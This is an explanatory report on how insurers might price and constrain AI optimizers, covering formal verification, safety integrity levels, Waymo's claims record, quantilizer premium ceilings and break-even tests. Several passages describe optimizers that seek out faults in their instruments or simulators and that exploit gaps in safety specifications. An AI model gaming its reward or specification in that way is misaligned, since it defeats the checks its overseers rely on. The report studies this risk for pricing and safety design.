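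### What a proof leaves open

Suppose the delivery company has proved that no deadline requires an average speed above 15 kilometres per hour. The proof is valid for its world model, but that model starts the clock when the rider leaves the restaurant, so it leaves out time spent waiting for food. The app starts the clock when the rider accepts the order. If the food is six minutes late, a rider with a 20-minute deadline has 14 minutes left to cover five kilometres, which requires an average speed of more than 21 kilometres per hour.

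Suppose the company then corrects the clock. The optimizer can no longer save minutes by setting short deadlines, so it turns to the next easiest saving, which is to give riders a new order the moment they finish the last one. Riders lose the gaps in which they used to rest, and in the tenth hour of a shift, a tired rider fails to see a pedestrian. Every plan met the written requirement, which did not mention rest. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that Goodhart's law applies to safety specifications too, so a stronger optimizer needs a more accurate specification.

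They also give a formula for the effect of errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in the real world with probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

Suppose the delivery company's model is wrong about one delivery in a million. Over a week of 50,000 deliveries, the guarantee has at least a 95% chance of holding. Over a year of 2.6 million deliveries, that minimum falls to 7%. The real chance of a safe year is much higher, because 7% is a minimum and most errors in a map injure nobody. But the underwriter of an annual policy can't treat a guarantee for a single plan as a guarantee for the year.

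The company can reduce both gaps. The model can allow any wait up to ten minutes instead of assuming one waiting time, and the proof then has to hold for every wait in that range. This makes deadlines longer, so the company gives up more by being cautious. The company can also install a monitor that checks the assumptions during operation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for driverless cars, which would switch to a simpler backup system when conditions no longer match the model. For a delivery, the app could extend the deadline whenever the food was late. The underwriter could also use the monitor's records to estimate ε.

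Critics object that the world is too complicated to model accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This reply is stronger for insurance than for safety in general, because an insurer can make a written assumption a condition of the policy.

### Progress by late 2026

Dalrymple was the first director of the programme that Ammann now runs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that backs high-risk research, funds it. The programme began in 2024, aiming to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in industry under mathematical guarantees. It has since moved away from the kind of optimizer a delivery company uses.

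According to *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, by December 2026 ARIA had cancelled a planned second round of funding for systems that act on the physical world and was instead putting £22 million of the programme's £59 million budget into eight cybersecurity projects. It had also cancelled a plan to build specialized AI for the work, because Dalrymple now expected ordinary AI models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). The £18 million set aside for that plan went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

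Two of the earlier projects come closest to a commercial optimizer. One team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers, built mathematical models of the processes and was still developing and testing products with industrial partners. The other project, according to the University of Oxford (2025), set out with help from companies to provide guarantees for AI that runs business processes. Ammann lists transport routing, fleet planning and stock management among possible later uses, but the programme ends in late 2027.

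Verification has worked well on narrower problems. Ammann cites an American military project in which formally verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a crewed helicopter. The proofs concerned what a program does on a processor, which is much easier to model than a street at lunchtime. A delivery company can realistically obtain a proof about its filter, but not about its accident rate.

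### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants and refineries already use numerical ratings for safeguards that are separate from the systems they restrain. If an optimizer pushes a reactor too hot, a separate shutdown system detects the temperature and closes the fuel valve. The international standard IEC 61511 gives each such safeguard a safety integrity level, or SIL, based on how often it fails when needed. A SIL 1 safeguard fails between once in 10 and once in 100 times. Each higher level, up to SIL 4, cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten.

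Engineers start from the risk they are willing to accept. Suppose the optimizer lets the reactor overheat once every five years, and a relief valve prevents 99 of every 100 explosions that would result. Without a shutdown system, the reactor would explode 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year. If the company will accept one explosion in 100,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed, which is within SIL 2.

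The rating depends on how often the shutdown system is tested, because it may develop a fault that nobody notices until a test or an emergency. Its average chance of failing when needed is roughly the yearly rate of hidden faults times the years between tests, divided by two. With one hidden fault per century and a test every year, that is 0.01 × 1 ÷ 2, or 1 in 200. With a test every four years, it is 1 in 50, and the system drops to SIL 1 even though the equipment is the same.

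A safeguard can easily lapse, as one did at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but it didn't work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. The tank overflowed, and the resulting explosion injured 43 people.

A SIL also doesn't measure how often the optimizer needs the safeguard. If an aggressive setting made the reactor overheat every year instead of every five years, the shutdown system would still be SIL 2, but the explosion rate would be five times as high. An insurer judging how hard a plant runs its optimizer therefore needs to know how many times the shutdown system has acted, as well as its rating. For the delivery company, the equivalent is how often the run-time filter blocks a plan.

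IEC 61511 also lets engineers assume that a plant's ordinary control system reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, unless they build it to the same standard as a shutdown system. By the same reasoning, an underwriter should give much less credit to a speed limit inside the dispatch optimizer than to a filter that runs separately and that the optimizer can't change.

Property insurers take these systems into account, but only in a general way. FM publishes a standard on safety controls, and its testing arm certifies components for them. Insurers' engineers visit large plants, look for overdue tests and disabled safeguards, and give the site a rating that affects the price and amount of cover. No insurer appears to publish a discount for moving from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The property policy covers damage to the plant itself, so a discount on it does not fully reflect the safeguard's value to neighbours,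 whose injuries come under the liability policy.

### Waymo's claims record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, gave its claims history to the reinsurer Swiss Re. Their first joint study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix, and Waymo (2023) reported no injury claims from those miles. According to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Waymo had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers in the same ZIP codes.

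The next study, Waymo (2024), covered 25.3 million miles in four cities. It reported nine property damage claims, 88% fewer than the 78 Swiss Re predicted for human drivers, and two injury claims, 92% fewer than the predicted 26. Swiss Re based its predictions on more than 500,000 claims over 200 billion miles. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with human drivers in recent cars with modern driver-assistance systems.

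This is much better evidence than a questionnaire, because claims are what a liability insurer pays for and Swiss Re had its own data for comparison. But there were only two injury claims, and both were still open when the study came out. If Swiss Re's prediction of 26 claims is right, chance could make a true reduction of 72% look like 92%. Waymo also has a commercial interest in the result.

The average may hide situations in which the system does worse. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding that matched 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human drivers in similar conditions. The automated vehicles were less likely to have accidents in most situations, but more likely at dawn or dusk and while turning. This method doesn't require mileage data, whereas accident rates can be compared only for operators that publish their mileage.

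For a firm deciding how hard to run its optimizer, the bigger limitation is that Swiss Re compared Waymo's system with human drivers, and nobody published claims data comparing more and less cautious settings of the system. The record could therefore justify a lower premium for using the system, as Lemonade's discount does, but it doesn't show how much a more conservative setting is worth.

### How much a short record counts

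Insurers have a standard way to combine a customer's own record with the average for similar customers. They give the customer's record a weight Z, between 0 and 1, and the average a weight of 1 − Z. In a common version of the formula:

Z = w / (w + K)

Here w is the amount of experience, such as miles or deliveries. K is large when individual records vary a lot by chance, and small when customers really differ from one another.

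*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies a more elaborate version to 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four cities. Each city's own record received a weight between 0.12 and 0.46. If the record of a delivery company with half the usual accident rate received weights like those, the company's estimated risk would fall by only 6% to 23%, and a premium based on the estimate would fall by about as much.

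Software updates reduce the weight further. Jang treats each release of a driving system as a sudden change in the risk, whereas a human driver changes slowly. Suppose K for the delivery company is 10 million deliveries. A year's record of 2.6 million deliveries then gets a weight of 0.21. If the insurer counts only the 200,000 deliveries since an update four weeks ago, the weight falls to 0.02, and the company's good record has almost no effect.

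Jang's model still uses the older record. It estimates separately how much risk varies between versions and between cities, so evidence from one version or city counts partly towards another. The notice of new versions therefore has financial value. If the company can show that an update changed only the app's colours, the insurer has reason to keep counting the earlier deliveries.

### Cover for smart contracts

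A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds and moves money automatically. Its behaviour depends almost entirely on its code, which anyone can usually read, so engineers can prove far more about it than about a delivery route. If sellers of cover gave discounts for formal proofs anywhere, they would probably do so for smart contracts.

No seller of cover for smart contracts appears to publish a lower rate for formally verified code than for code that experts have only reviewed. Sellers appear to treat code reviews as a requirement or as one factor among many. Nexus Mutual, which sells cover to its members, for years based prices on how much of their own money members had staked on a contract's safety. Members might stake more on a verified contract, which would lower its price, but the price could not fall below 2.6% of the covered amount per year. Once a contract reached that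 floor, further proof saved its users nothing. Sherlock, a security firm, sold cover for contracts it had reviewed itself, much as AIUC insures agents it has certified.

In March 2023, an attacker took about $197 million from Euler, a lending service whose code six firms had examined. The flaw was in a function added the year before, which let users give away their deposits without a check that they could still repay their loans. Sherlock, which had reviewed that update, accepted that it had missed the flaw and agreed to pay about $4.5 million, roughly 2% of the loss. The attacker later returned most of the money.

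In November 2025, attackers took more than $100 million from the exchange Balancer by repeatedly exploiting tiny rounding errors, even though its reviewers had included a specialist in formal verification. An attacker searches a contract for any profitable move its rules permit, much as an aggressive optimizer searches delivery plans, so the loss is a warning about verified optimizers too. An insurer would want to know what the verification covered and whether the code had changed since.

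### Terms that hold the setting in place

An insurer that gives credit for a 20-minute deadline needs a policy term that keeps the deadline in place. American property policies offer a model. Under a common endorsement, the insurer won't pay for a fire if the owner knew the sprinklers were out of action and didn't report it, or failed to keep them working. An owner who has to shut off part of the system because of a leak or frozen pipe doesn't need to report it if full protection returns within 48 hours. A delivery company could similarly agree to keep its filter running and to report any failure that lasts more than two days.

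The insurer could write this promise into the policy as a warranty, a commitment that something is true or will remain true, or make the setting a condition the company must meet before the insurer owes anything. It could also exclude trips on faster deadlines from coverage. The wording should name the speed, the software version and the hours it applies to, because a promise to "operate the system conservatively" would leave a court to decide what that meant.

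Suppose the company warrants a 20-minute deadline, but a manager switches to 12 minutes from noon to 2 p.m. One rider hits a pedestrian at 1 p.m., and another hits one at 6 p.m. Under older English law, the breach ended the cover, so the insurer could have refused both claims. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a breach only suspends cover while it lasts, so the insurer would have to pay for the 6 p.m. accident. It could refuse the 1 p.m. claim unless the company showed that the faster deadline could not have increased the risk of that accident. In New York, a breach of warranty defeats a claim only if it materially increased the risk of loss, and laws in other American states differ.

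The company can also lose cover by misdescribing its system in its application. If a British company carelessly described a 12-minute system as a 20-minute one, and the insurer would have charged more had it known, the insurer may reduce every claim payment in proportion. If it charged £80,000 but would have charged £100,000, it could pay 80% of each claim, or £800,000 for a £1 million injury. If the company misled the insurer deliberately or recklessly, the insurer can cancel the policy from the start, refuse every claim and keep the premium.

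Senior managers may say they didn't know about the lunchtime change, but in Britain a company applying for insurance also has to disclose what a reasonable search would have revealed, and its dispatch log is an obvious place to look. Two-person control over the setting protects the company as well as the public, because one impatient manager can't then put its insurance at risk.

Monitoring creates duties for the insurer as well. If it receives the log each week, sees 12-minute deadlines and keeps accepting premiums without objecting, a court may decide it has given up the right to refuse a claim because of those deadlines. An insurer that doesn't want to read the data may therefore prefer not to receive it. Automatic alerts would help, and the company could send only each trip's deadline and software version, without customers' addresses.

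Refusing a claim also hurts the pedestrian if the company can't pay. Motor insurance laws often require an insurer to pay a victim even when the policyholder has broken a condition, but those laws may not cover electric bikes. A less drastic term would raise the company's deductible for accidents on faster trips, say from $5,000 to $250,000. The insurer would pay the pedestrian in full and then collect the deductible from the company, so the insurer would bear the risk that the company couldn't pay. It would probably ask a small company for a deposit or a bank guarantee first.

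## Pricing a rare harm caused by an optimizer

An insurance policy can require a company to keep its optimizer at an agreed setting, but the insurer still has to price the remaining risk. For common accidents, it can start from past claims. Accidents that could ruin a company are too rare for that, so the price of covering them depends largely on how the insurer handles uncertainty.

### The three parts of a premium

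An insurer builds a premium from three parts:

premium = expected claims + expenses + cost of capital

Expected claims are the chance of a loss multiplied by its size. Expenses include commissions, staff and inspections. Capital is money the insurer keeps so that it can still pay claims in a bad year. Its investors could earn a return on that money elsewhere, so premiums have to include a return for them.

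Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 delivery bikes against theft, and each bike has a 5% chance a year of a $2,000 claim. Expected claims are $100 per bike. The insurer will pay about 500 claims a year, and the total should exceed that by more than about 56 in only one year in 200. To cover those extra claims, it needs about $11 of extra capital per bike, and a 10% return on that adds about $1. With $40 of expenses, the premium is $141. The insurer can check each of these figures against last year's accounts.

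Now suppose the insurer covers 100 chemical plants, each with an optimizer that might cause an explosion and do $50 million of damage to the neighbours. It believes each plant would have such an explosion once in 1,000 years, so expected claims are $50,000 per plant. The engineering study that each plant needs costs $100,000. Two explosions in the same year are very unlikely, so $50 million of capital is enough in more than 99.5% of years. Each plant's share of that capital is $500,000, and a 10% return on it is $50,000. The premium is the sum of the expected claims, the study and the return, or $200,000 per plant.

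Those three figures are all less reliable than the ones for bikes. The expected claims are based on a rate that nobody has observed. The expenses don't fall as the plant gets safer, because a careful plant takes as long to inspect as a careless one. The capital figure is calculated as if explosions at different plants were independent.

### One optimizer in a hundred plants

That last assumption fails if all 100 plants use the same optimizer and the danger comes from a faulty update. Each plant still has a 1-in-1,000 chance of exploding in a given year, but if one explodes, they all do, and the insurer needs $5 billion to pay the claims.

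| Per plant, per year | Independent failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expenses | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost of capital | $50,000 | $5,000,000 |
| Premium | $200,000 | $5,150,000 |

A large reinsurer could also hold the same $5 billion against hurricanes and earthquakes, so each plant would pay less for that capital. An insurer might instead hold too little. European solvency rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, which leaves out a once-in-1,000-years event. On these figures, an insurer could charge $150,000, hold no capital against the shared failure, and go bankrupt if it happened.

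A conservative setting that halves the chance of an explosion takes $25,000 off expected claims in either column of the table, or about 12% of the first premium and 0.5% of the second. When capital makes up most of the price, an insurer can offer a firm little discount for lowering its accident rate.

A safeguard that still works when the shared optimizer goes wrong is worth much more, because the insurer no longer has to set aside $50 million for that plant in case all the others fail too. A shutdown system on separate equipment might qualify, but a run-time filter that the same developer supplies to every plant might not, since a bad update could also reach the filter.

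Cyber insurers have already paid for a failure of this kind. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Trout reports that it cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion and that, according to early reports, premiums have not risen much since. Insurers coped with that loss, but he also collects estimates that put U.S. insured losses from a true cyber catastrophe at about $24 billion to $30 billion, many times as much.

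### What a clean record proves

Suppose one of the plants has run its optimizer for 1,000 days without an accident. If the chance of an explosion on any day is p, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives a simple rule. After n clean and independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about:

3 / n

For 1,000 days without an accident, the limit is 0.003 explosions a day, or about 1.1 a year. At $50 million each, that is roughly $55 million a year, which is more than the policy would pay for one explosion. That record is therefore compatible with almost any premium the insurer might charge.

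The insurer would charge less than the upper limit. Some statisticians count a clean record as half an accident, which gives expected claims of $9 million a year. Others count it as one accident, which gives $18 million. Engineers could instead estimate the risk from the equipment itself. The reactor in the earlier example overheated once in five years but, with its relief valve and shutdown system, would explode only once in 100,000 years, which gives expected claims of $500 a year.

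The engineers' figure assumes that the valve and the shutdown system fail independently. If a maintenance error has disabled both in one overheating out of 1,000, that alone adds $10,000 a year, 20 times the original estimate. An underwriter who sees $500 in one report and $9 million in another has good reason to ask what the first one left out.

Confirming an explosion rate of at most once in 1,000 years per plant takes 3,000 plant-years without an explosion, or 30 years for 100 plants. Plants that exactly meet this target have only a 5% chance of passing the test. Showing that a conservative setting deserves a discount takes even more data. The insurer would need nearly 50,000 plant-years under each setting to distinguish a rate of once in 1,000 years from once in 2,000.

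The rule also assumes that the future resembles the past. If the reactor is dangerous only during a cold snap that comes about once a decade, there is a three-in-four chance that 1,000 days of operation include no such weather.

### Why an optimizer's record is worth less

An optimizer can end up searching for the situations in which its own instruments are wrong. Human operators make mistakes, but they don't do this. Carey cites simulated creatures that learned to move by exploiting errors in how the simulator handled collisions, which gave them free energy. Nobody had told them to look for the errors, but the search kept whatever scored well.

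Suppose one delivery plan in 10,000 contains a dangerous mistake that makes it look faster than any sound plan. A dispatcher who picks plans without regard to how fast they look will choose a flawed one about once in 10,000 decisions. An optimizer that compares 1,000 plans for each decision will find and choose a flawed one about 9.5% of the time. If it compares 10,000, it will do so about 63% of the time, even though flawed plans are no more common. An insurer that set premiums from claims under the smaller search would charge far too little for the larger one, and a company can switch to the larger search by buying a faster computer.

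Everitt and colleagues point out that the system in their examples prefers exactly the situations that are faulty, which would be very unlikely if faults struck at random. In their simplified model, if good options are common and at most 0.1% of situations are faulty, a system that picks at random among the high-scoring situations loses at most about 6% of the achievable reward. Ordinary learning systems can lose nearly all of it under the same conditions. They call the general version of their method unsuitable for practical use, so underwriters can't use the 6% figure to set a premium. A more useful warning for them is that a little randomness is not enough. In one of the paper's examples, most actions lead to the faulty situation, and a system that occasionally acts at random still spends nearly all its time there.

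Updates weaken the record further. If the 100 plants install a new version every quarter, each version runs for only 25 plant-years. With no explosions in that time, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.12 explosions per plant per year, or $6 million in expected claims. Counting older versions as partial evidence, as Jang's model does, would lower that figure.

The size of the errors matters as well as their number. If an optimizer's errors follow a bell curve, comparing 10,000 plans instead of 100 makes the largest error only about 50% larger. Some errors have a heavier tail, so very large ones are much more common. If errors twice as large are only four times rarer, the same increase in search makes the largest error ten times as large. An insurer can't tell which case it faces from a few months of ordinary operation.

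Claims can have heavy tails too. Suppose the smallest serious claim is $1 million and each tenfold increase in size makes a claim about 16 times rarer. The average claim is then $6 million. Only one claim in 250 exceeds $100 million, but these make up 40% of the total cost. An insurer with 50 claims on file has an 82% chance of having seen no claim that large. Its average will then tend to be about $3.6 million, so it will charge far too little without any sign of a mistake.

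### A premium ceiling from the quantilizer bound

If the optimizer is a quantilizer, the insurer can also start from the expected harm of the trusted human dispatchers, because the quantilizer's expected harm can't exceed 1/q times theirs. Suppose the dispatchers' plans lead to $2 million of claims a year. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 then has expected claims of at most $4 million a year, and one with q = 0.1 at most $20 million.

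The company will not like those ceilings, because even in the milder setting the ceiling is twice the cost of human dispatchers. An insurer that charged the full ceiling would penalize the company for installing a cautious system. The ceiling is still useful because an ordinary optimizer has none. An insurer could charge for $4 million at first and refund the difference if claims came in lower, much as the nuclear pools returned money from their reserves.

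The insurer can also calculate the ceiling on the first day, without any record of the optimizer's own behavior. The ceiling still holds after an update to the scoring system, because the proof applies to any score, as long as the company keeps the same trusted plans and the same q. This may be the quantilizer's main advantage for an insurer that would otherwise have to start again every quarter.

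The same bound applies to single disasters, so the chance that one plan causes a $50 million accident is at most 1/q times the chance that a dispatcher's plan would. The insurer can therefore use its decades of claims from human dispatching to price such an accident, even though no quantilizer has caused one.

### Where the ceiling gives way

The $2 million is only what the dispatchers' plans have cost so far. MIRI warns that a quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of trusted actions, and an insurer likewise depends strongly on its estimate of what those actions cost. If the dispatchers have worked for ten years without a $50 million accident, such accidents could still happen up to 0.3 times a year by the 3/n rule, adding as much as $15 million to expected claims. The ceiling at q = 0.5 would then be $34 million instead of $4 million.

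An insurer can shrink that figure by pooling records. If 300 similar delivery companies with human dispatchers each had ten years without such an accident, the limit would fall to $50,000 a year, and q = 0.5 would double it to $100,000. Pooling works only if the other companies' dispatchers make similar plans in similar streets. Faster bikes or busier roads would make the past records weaker evidence, even if the software stayed the same.

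The bound also assumes that a given plan costs the same whoever chose it, but a jury might award more against a company that left the choice to a machine. If awards doubled, the bound on claims would double too, although the number of injuries would not change.

The quantilizer bound limits the average harm at each company, but it doesn't stop companies from failing together. If 100 companies use the same flawed score, their quantilizers will all favour the same kind of bad plan in the same week, and the insurer will still need enough capital to cover that week's losses.

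The most serious gap is harm that builds up over several decisions. Suppose the system assigns a rider ten orders in a row and quantilizes each assignment separately at q = 0.5. The factors multiply, so a harmful sequence can become up to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. If $10,000 of the dispatchers' yearly claims came from riders who got ten orders without a break, those claims alone could grow to more than $10 million, even though each assignment would have looked ordinary.

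The company would need a q of about 0.93 at each step to hold the whole sequence to a factor of two. The system would then choose from the best 93% of ordinary assignments, which is hardly different from copying the dispatchers. The company could instead quantilize all ten assignments as one plan, but it may have too few complete sequences on file to choose from. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* handles long series of decisions by assuming, in effect, that the harm adds up step by step. A rider's exhaustion doesn't add up that way, so an insurer should identify which harms depend on the sequence of decisions before it relies on the ceiling.

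### The extra charge for ambiguity

Insurers distinguish between risks they can measure and risks whose odds are in doubt. Economists call doubt about the odds ambiguity. Suppose one competent engineer puts the chance of a $50 million explosion at a plant at 1 in 10,000 a year, and another puts it at 1 in 1,000. Expected annual claims are $5,000 by the first estimate and $50,000 by the second. An insurer that gave both estimates equal weight and didn't mind ambiguity would use the average, $27,500. One that disliked ambiguity would charge closer to $50,000.

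In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) surveyed actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers, and found that all three groups would charge more for ambiguous risks. Their prices also seemed to depend on reference points, such as the expected loss and the fear of insolvency. That fear gives the extra charge some economic sense. An insurer that must survive whichever estimate of the risk is right has to hold capital for the worse case, and the extra charge helps pay for that capital.

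Kunreuther and colleagues sorted risks by whether the probability and size of the loss were known. Both are known for bike theft, but usually neither is known for a fault in a new optimizer, so such a fault should carry the largest charge.

The size of the charge is harder to predict. Dietz and Niehoerster (2019) write that insurers appear to use simple rules of thumb to add it. Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, notes that the usual methods of pricing catastrophes leave out ambiguity about the models themselves. If both are right, underwriters add the charge by judgment after the model has produced its number. Competition may also reduce it. In laboratory markets where people sold each other insurance, prices came close to the expected loss and ambiguity made no difference, but those sellers weren't risking their own companies.

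Trout reports that cyber insurance premiums typically run from 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, and premiums for technology firms' professional cover from 0.3% to 3%. Insurers told him they might cover developers of the most advanced AI models against catastrophes for 6% to 10% of the limit, with limits up to a few hundred million dollars. He expects no insurer to offer limits well beyond $500 million without government action.

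An insurer that had to set aside the full limit and wanted a 10% return on it would charge a premium of 10% of the limit even if it thought a loss almost impossible. A 10% premium therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the insurer expects a disaster once a decade, so an AI developer that made its system twice as safe might see hardly any change in the quote.

Insurance prices can also be too low in a new market. According to Trout, insurers entering a new line often sell small policies with little analysis and learn from the claims, and competitors may underprice to win customers and data. When the harm is rare, insurers learn late. Suppose an insurer covers ten plants and assumes that each has one explosion in 1,000 years, when the true rate is one in 100. It still has a 37% chance of seeing no explosions in the first decade, which would make competitors that charge more look overcautious.

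Bounding an optimizer may change the ambiguity part of the price more than any other part. Suppose the second engineer's estimate was higher because they worried the optimizer would try untested temperatures, and a verified bound rules those out. Both engineers might then settle between 1 and 2 in 10,000. Expected claims would be at most $10,000, and the insurer would have much less ambiguity to charge for. The plant could get this lower price without more years of claims data.

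### Recognised risks and unforeseen ones

Trout examined how insurers priced catastrophic cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concluded that insurers do fairly well with risks they recognise, even ones they can't measure, and badly with risks they haven't thought of.

The 2020 pandemic shows the difference. Life insurers had modelled pandemics for years, because a pandemic directly raises the claims they pay, and they came through fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Many believed their policies excluded pandemics, then lost in court.

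Terrorism is the clearest example of insurers failing to price this kind of harm. Before September 2001, commercial policies in the United States typically covered terrorism at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but American insurers had reacted little. The September 11 attacks then cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers responded by excluding terrorism or raising prices steeply, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Silent AI cover, in policies that neither mention nor exclude AI, is now in a similar position to terrorism cover before the attacks.

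The evidence is weaker than it looks because Trout decides which risks insurers had foreseen after he knows which ones hurt them. Insurers' successes also depended on limits and exclusions, as he acknowledges for nuclear and cyber cover, so they partly show insurers avoiding the worst losses. He adds that governments, markets and other businesses didn't foresee the events that insurers missed either. But his broader point, that an insurer does better once it has at least named a danger, fits the history of nuclear premiums, where a rough judgment was more accurate than the official calculation.

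A conservative setting may make unforeseen harms less likely, but it can't rule them out. A quantilizer picks only from plans that people have already used, so its accidents should mostly be of kinds that insurers have already paid for. An aggressive optimizer can find plans that no dispatcher has tried, and these can cause accidents that no underwriter has listed. No insurer has published data that would test this, and familiar steps can still add up to an unfamiliar harm, as in the linked assignments.

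### From a log to a price

Proeve writes that to price AI properly, an underwriter would need a measurement that predicts how often losses happen and how large they are, and a way to add up losses across many customers. He hasn't seen anyone demonstrate this in public. He quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that current AI tests were not designed for underwriting. According to the report, if nobody can test a model, insurers end up "pricing uncertainty rather than risk."

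Rare harms are easier to price for optimizers than for chatbots, because optimizers' logs already record events that come before accidents. Suppose that under human operators, a reactor comes within five degrees of its limit once a week, and the insurer knows from many plants that one such approach in 50,000 ends in an explosion. The insurer can then estimate one explosion in about 960 years, and update the estimate every week without waiting for an explosion.

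An optimizer, however, runs close to the limit on purpose, since output is highest there. It may come within five degrees of the limit every day and hold the temperature more steadily than any operator could. The old ratio would then predict an explosion every 137 years, which is probably too pessimistic if the sensors are accurate and could be far too optimistic if they aren't. The insurer would need a new ratio for each setting and could learn it only from accidents. The shutdown system's record is a better guide, because the system acts only when the optimizer has let the reactor get too hot.

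## Working out whether the savings cover the efficiency loss

Once a firm knows what its conservative setting costs and what an insurer would charge under each setting, it can write the break-even test as a formula. The conservative setting pays when:

E < (c × P) + (f × R) + (p × V)

All amounts are for an average year. E is the extra operating cost of the conservative setting. P is the premium for the policies that would pay for the harm, and c is the credit the insurer gives on that premium. R is the firm's retained losses, including legal bills, and f is the fraction by which the setting lowers them. V is the profit the firm would lose if it lost its insurance, or a customer that insists on insurance, and p is how much the setting lowers the chance of that.

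### Two invented firms

Suppose a manufacturer and a delivery fleet each spend $800 million a year on operations. Running its optimizer conservatively would add 0.5%, or $4 million a year, to each firm's operating costs. Neither firm is at risk of losing its insurance, so p is zero for now.

The manufacturer pays $5 million a year in liability premiums and retains $3 million of losses. Its insurer offers a 15% credit, worth $750,000, and its engineers expect retained losses to fall by 10%, saving another $300,000. The savings total $1.05 million, about a quarter of what the conservative setting costs, so the manufacturer would lose money by using it.

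Crashes cost the delivery fleet $30 million a year in premiums, deductibles and legal costs. If the conservative setting lowers all of these by 15%, the fleet saves $4.5 million, which is $500,000 more than it loses in efficiency.

The two settings cost the same, and the percentage savings are similar. The results differ because crashes take up 3.75% of the fleet's operating costs, while liability takes up only 1% of the manufacturer's. Leaving out the threat of lost cover, the test comes down to one line:

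efficiency loss < share of liability costs saved × liability costs as a share of operating costs

The manufacturer saves about 13% of a cost that makes up 1% of its budget, so the savings cover an efficiency loss of up to 0.13%. The fleet's savings cover a loss of up to 0.56%.

### What real firms pay

Businesses call the sum of their premiums, retained losses and risk-management overheads their total cost of risk. In the best-known survey, by the Risk and Insurance Management Society (RIMS), an association of corporate risk managers, this averaged $9.95 per $1,000 of revenue in 2018 (RIMS, 2019). An average firm would therefore save about 1% of revenue if it could do without accidents, premiums and a risk department. A conservative setting that cost 0.5% of revenue would have to halve the firm's total cost of risk to pay for itself.

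Much of that money is spent on risks that an optimizer's setting may not affect, such as storms and lawsuits against directors. RIMS (2017) gives separate liability costs for industrial firms in 2015, a group that includes machinery makers, builders and airlines. Among firms with revenue of up to $1 billion, the median liability cost was $2.65 per $1,000 of revenue, and a few firms with very high costs raised the average to $5.96. Among larger firms, the median was $1.24.

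If the invented manufacturer's revenue is close to its operating costs, it spends about $10 per $1,000 of revenue on liability, far more than most of these firms. If it spent the median for smaller firms, the same percentage savings would be less than $300,000 a year. The RIMS figures are old, but even if the median had since risen by 38%, as truckers' premiums per mile did between 2015 and 2024, it would still be below $4 per $1,000.

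The manufacturer might also save on other policies, because an explosion wrecks its own plant and injures its staff as well as the neighbours. The smaller industrial firms' average total cost of risk was $21.55 per $1,000, which would be about $17 million for a firm of this size. Cutting that total by 15% would save $2.6 million, still $1.4 million less than the efficiency loss.

In trucking, ATRI's *Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026), from the industry's own research institute, reports that fleets with more than 1,000 trucks paid 7.6 cents a mile in premiums in 2025, 5.4 cents in deductibles and self-insured losses, and 3.6 cents in litigation expenses. These costs total 16.6 cents a mile. They equal about 7% of the average cost of running a truck, which was $2.336 a mile (ATRI, 2026), and that is nearly twice the share in the invented fleet.

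Werner Enterprises (2026), a large American trucking company, spends in one quarter about what the invented fleet spends in a year. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $808.6 million and spent $41.9 million on insurance and claims. Cutting that expense by 15% would have saved $6.3 million, while a 0.5% efficiency loss would have cost about $4 million. Its adjusted operating income for the quarter was $11.9 million, so either amount would have been a large part of its earnings.

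### The most a refund could fund

An insurer can't refund more than the whole premium, so a credit can't cover an efficiency loss larger than the premium. The table estimates this limit for several sectors and shows how much of a loss a 15% credit would cover.

| Sector | Liability cost per $1,000 of revenue or operating cost | Efficiency loss a full refund could fund | Efficiency loss a 15% credit could fund |
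|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking, average premium | $45 | 4.5% | 0.68% |
| Industrial firms with revenue up to $1 billion, median premium | $2.60 | 0.26% | 0.04% |
| Larger industrial firms, median premium | $0.57 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| Hospitals, malpractice losses | $3.70 | 0.37% | 0.06% |
| Retailers, customer injuries | $1.20 | 0.12% | 0.02% |

The hospital and retail rows are rougher than the others because they measure total liability costs, not just premiums. ECRI's *2020 Aon/ASHRM Benchmark Report* (2020) puts hospitals' malpractice losses at $3,740 a year per occupied bed or its outpatient equivalent, leaving out claims above $2 million. The table assumes that a hospital takes in $1 million a year for each such bed. The retail row starts from a cost of risk of $5.93 per $1,000 of sales in 2016, projected by the actuarial firm Milliman and reported in Security Magazine's *Study Analyzes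 Retail Industry's Unique Risk Exposure*. Milliman's *Retail cost of risk* attributes about 20% of that to customer injuries.

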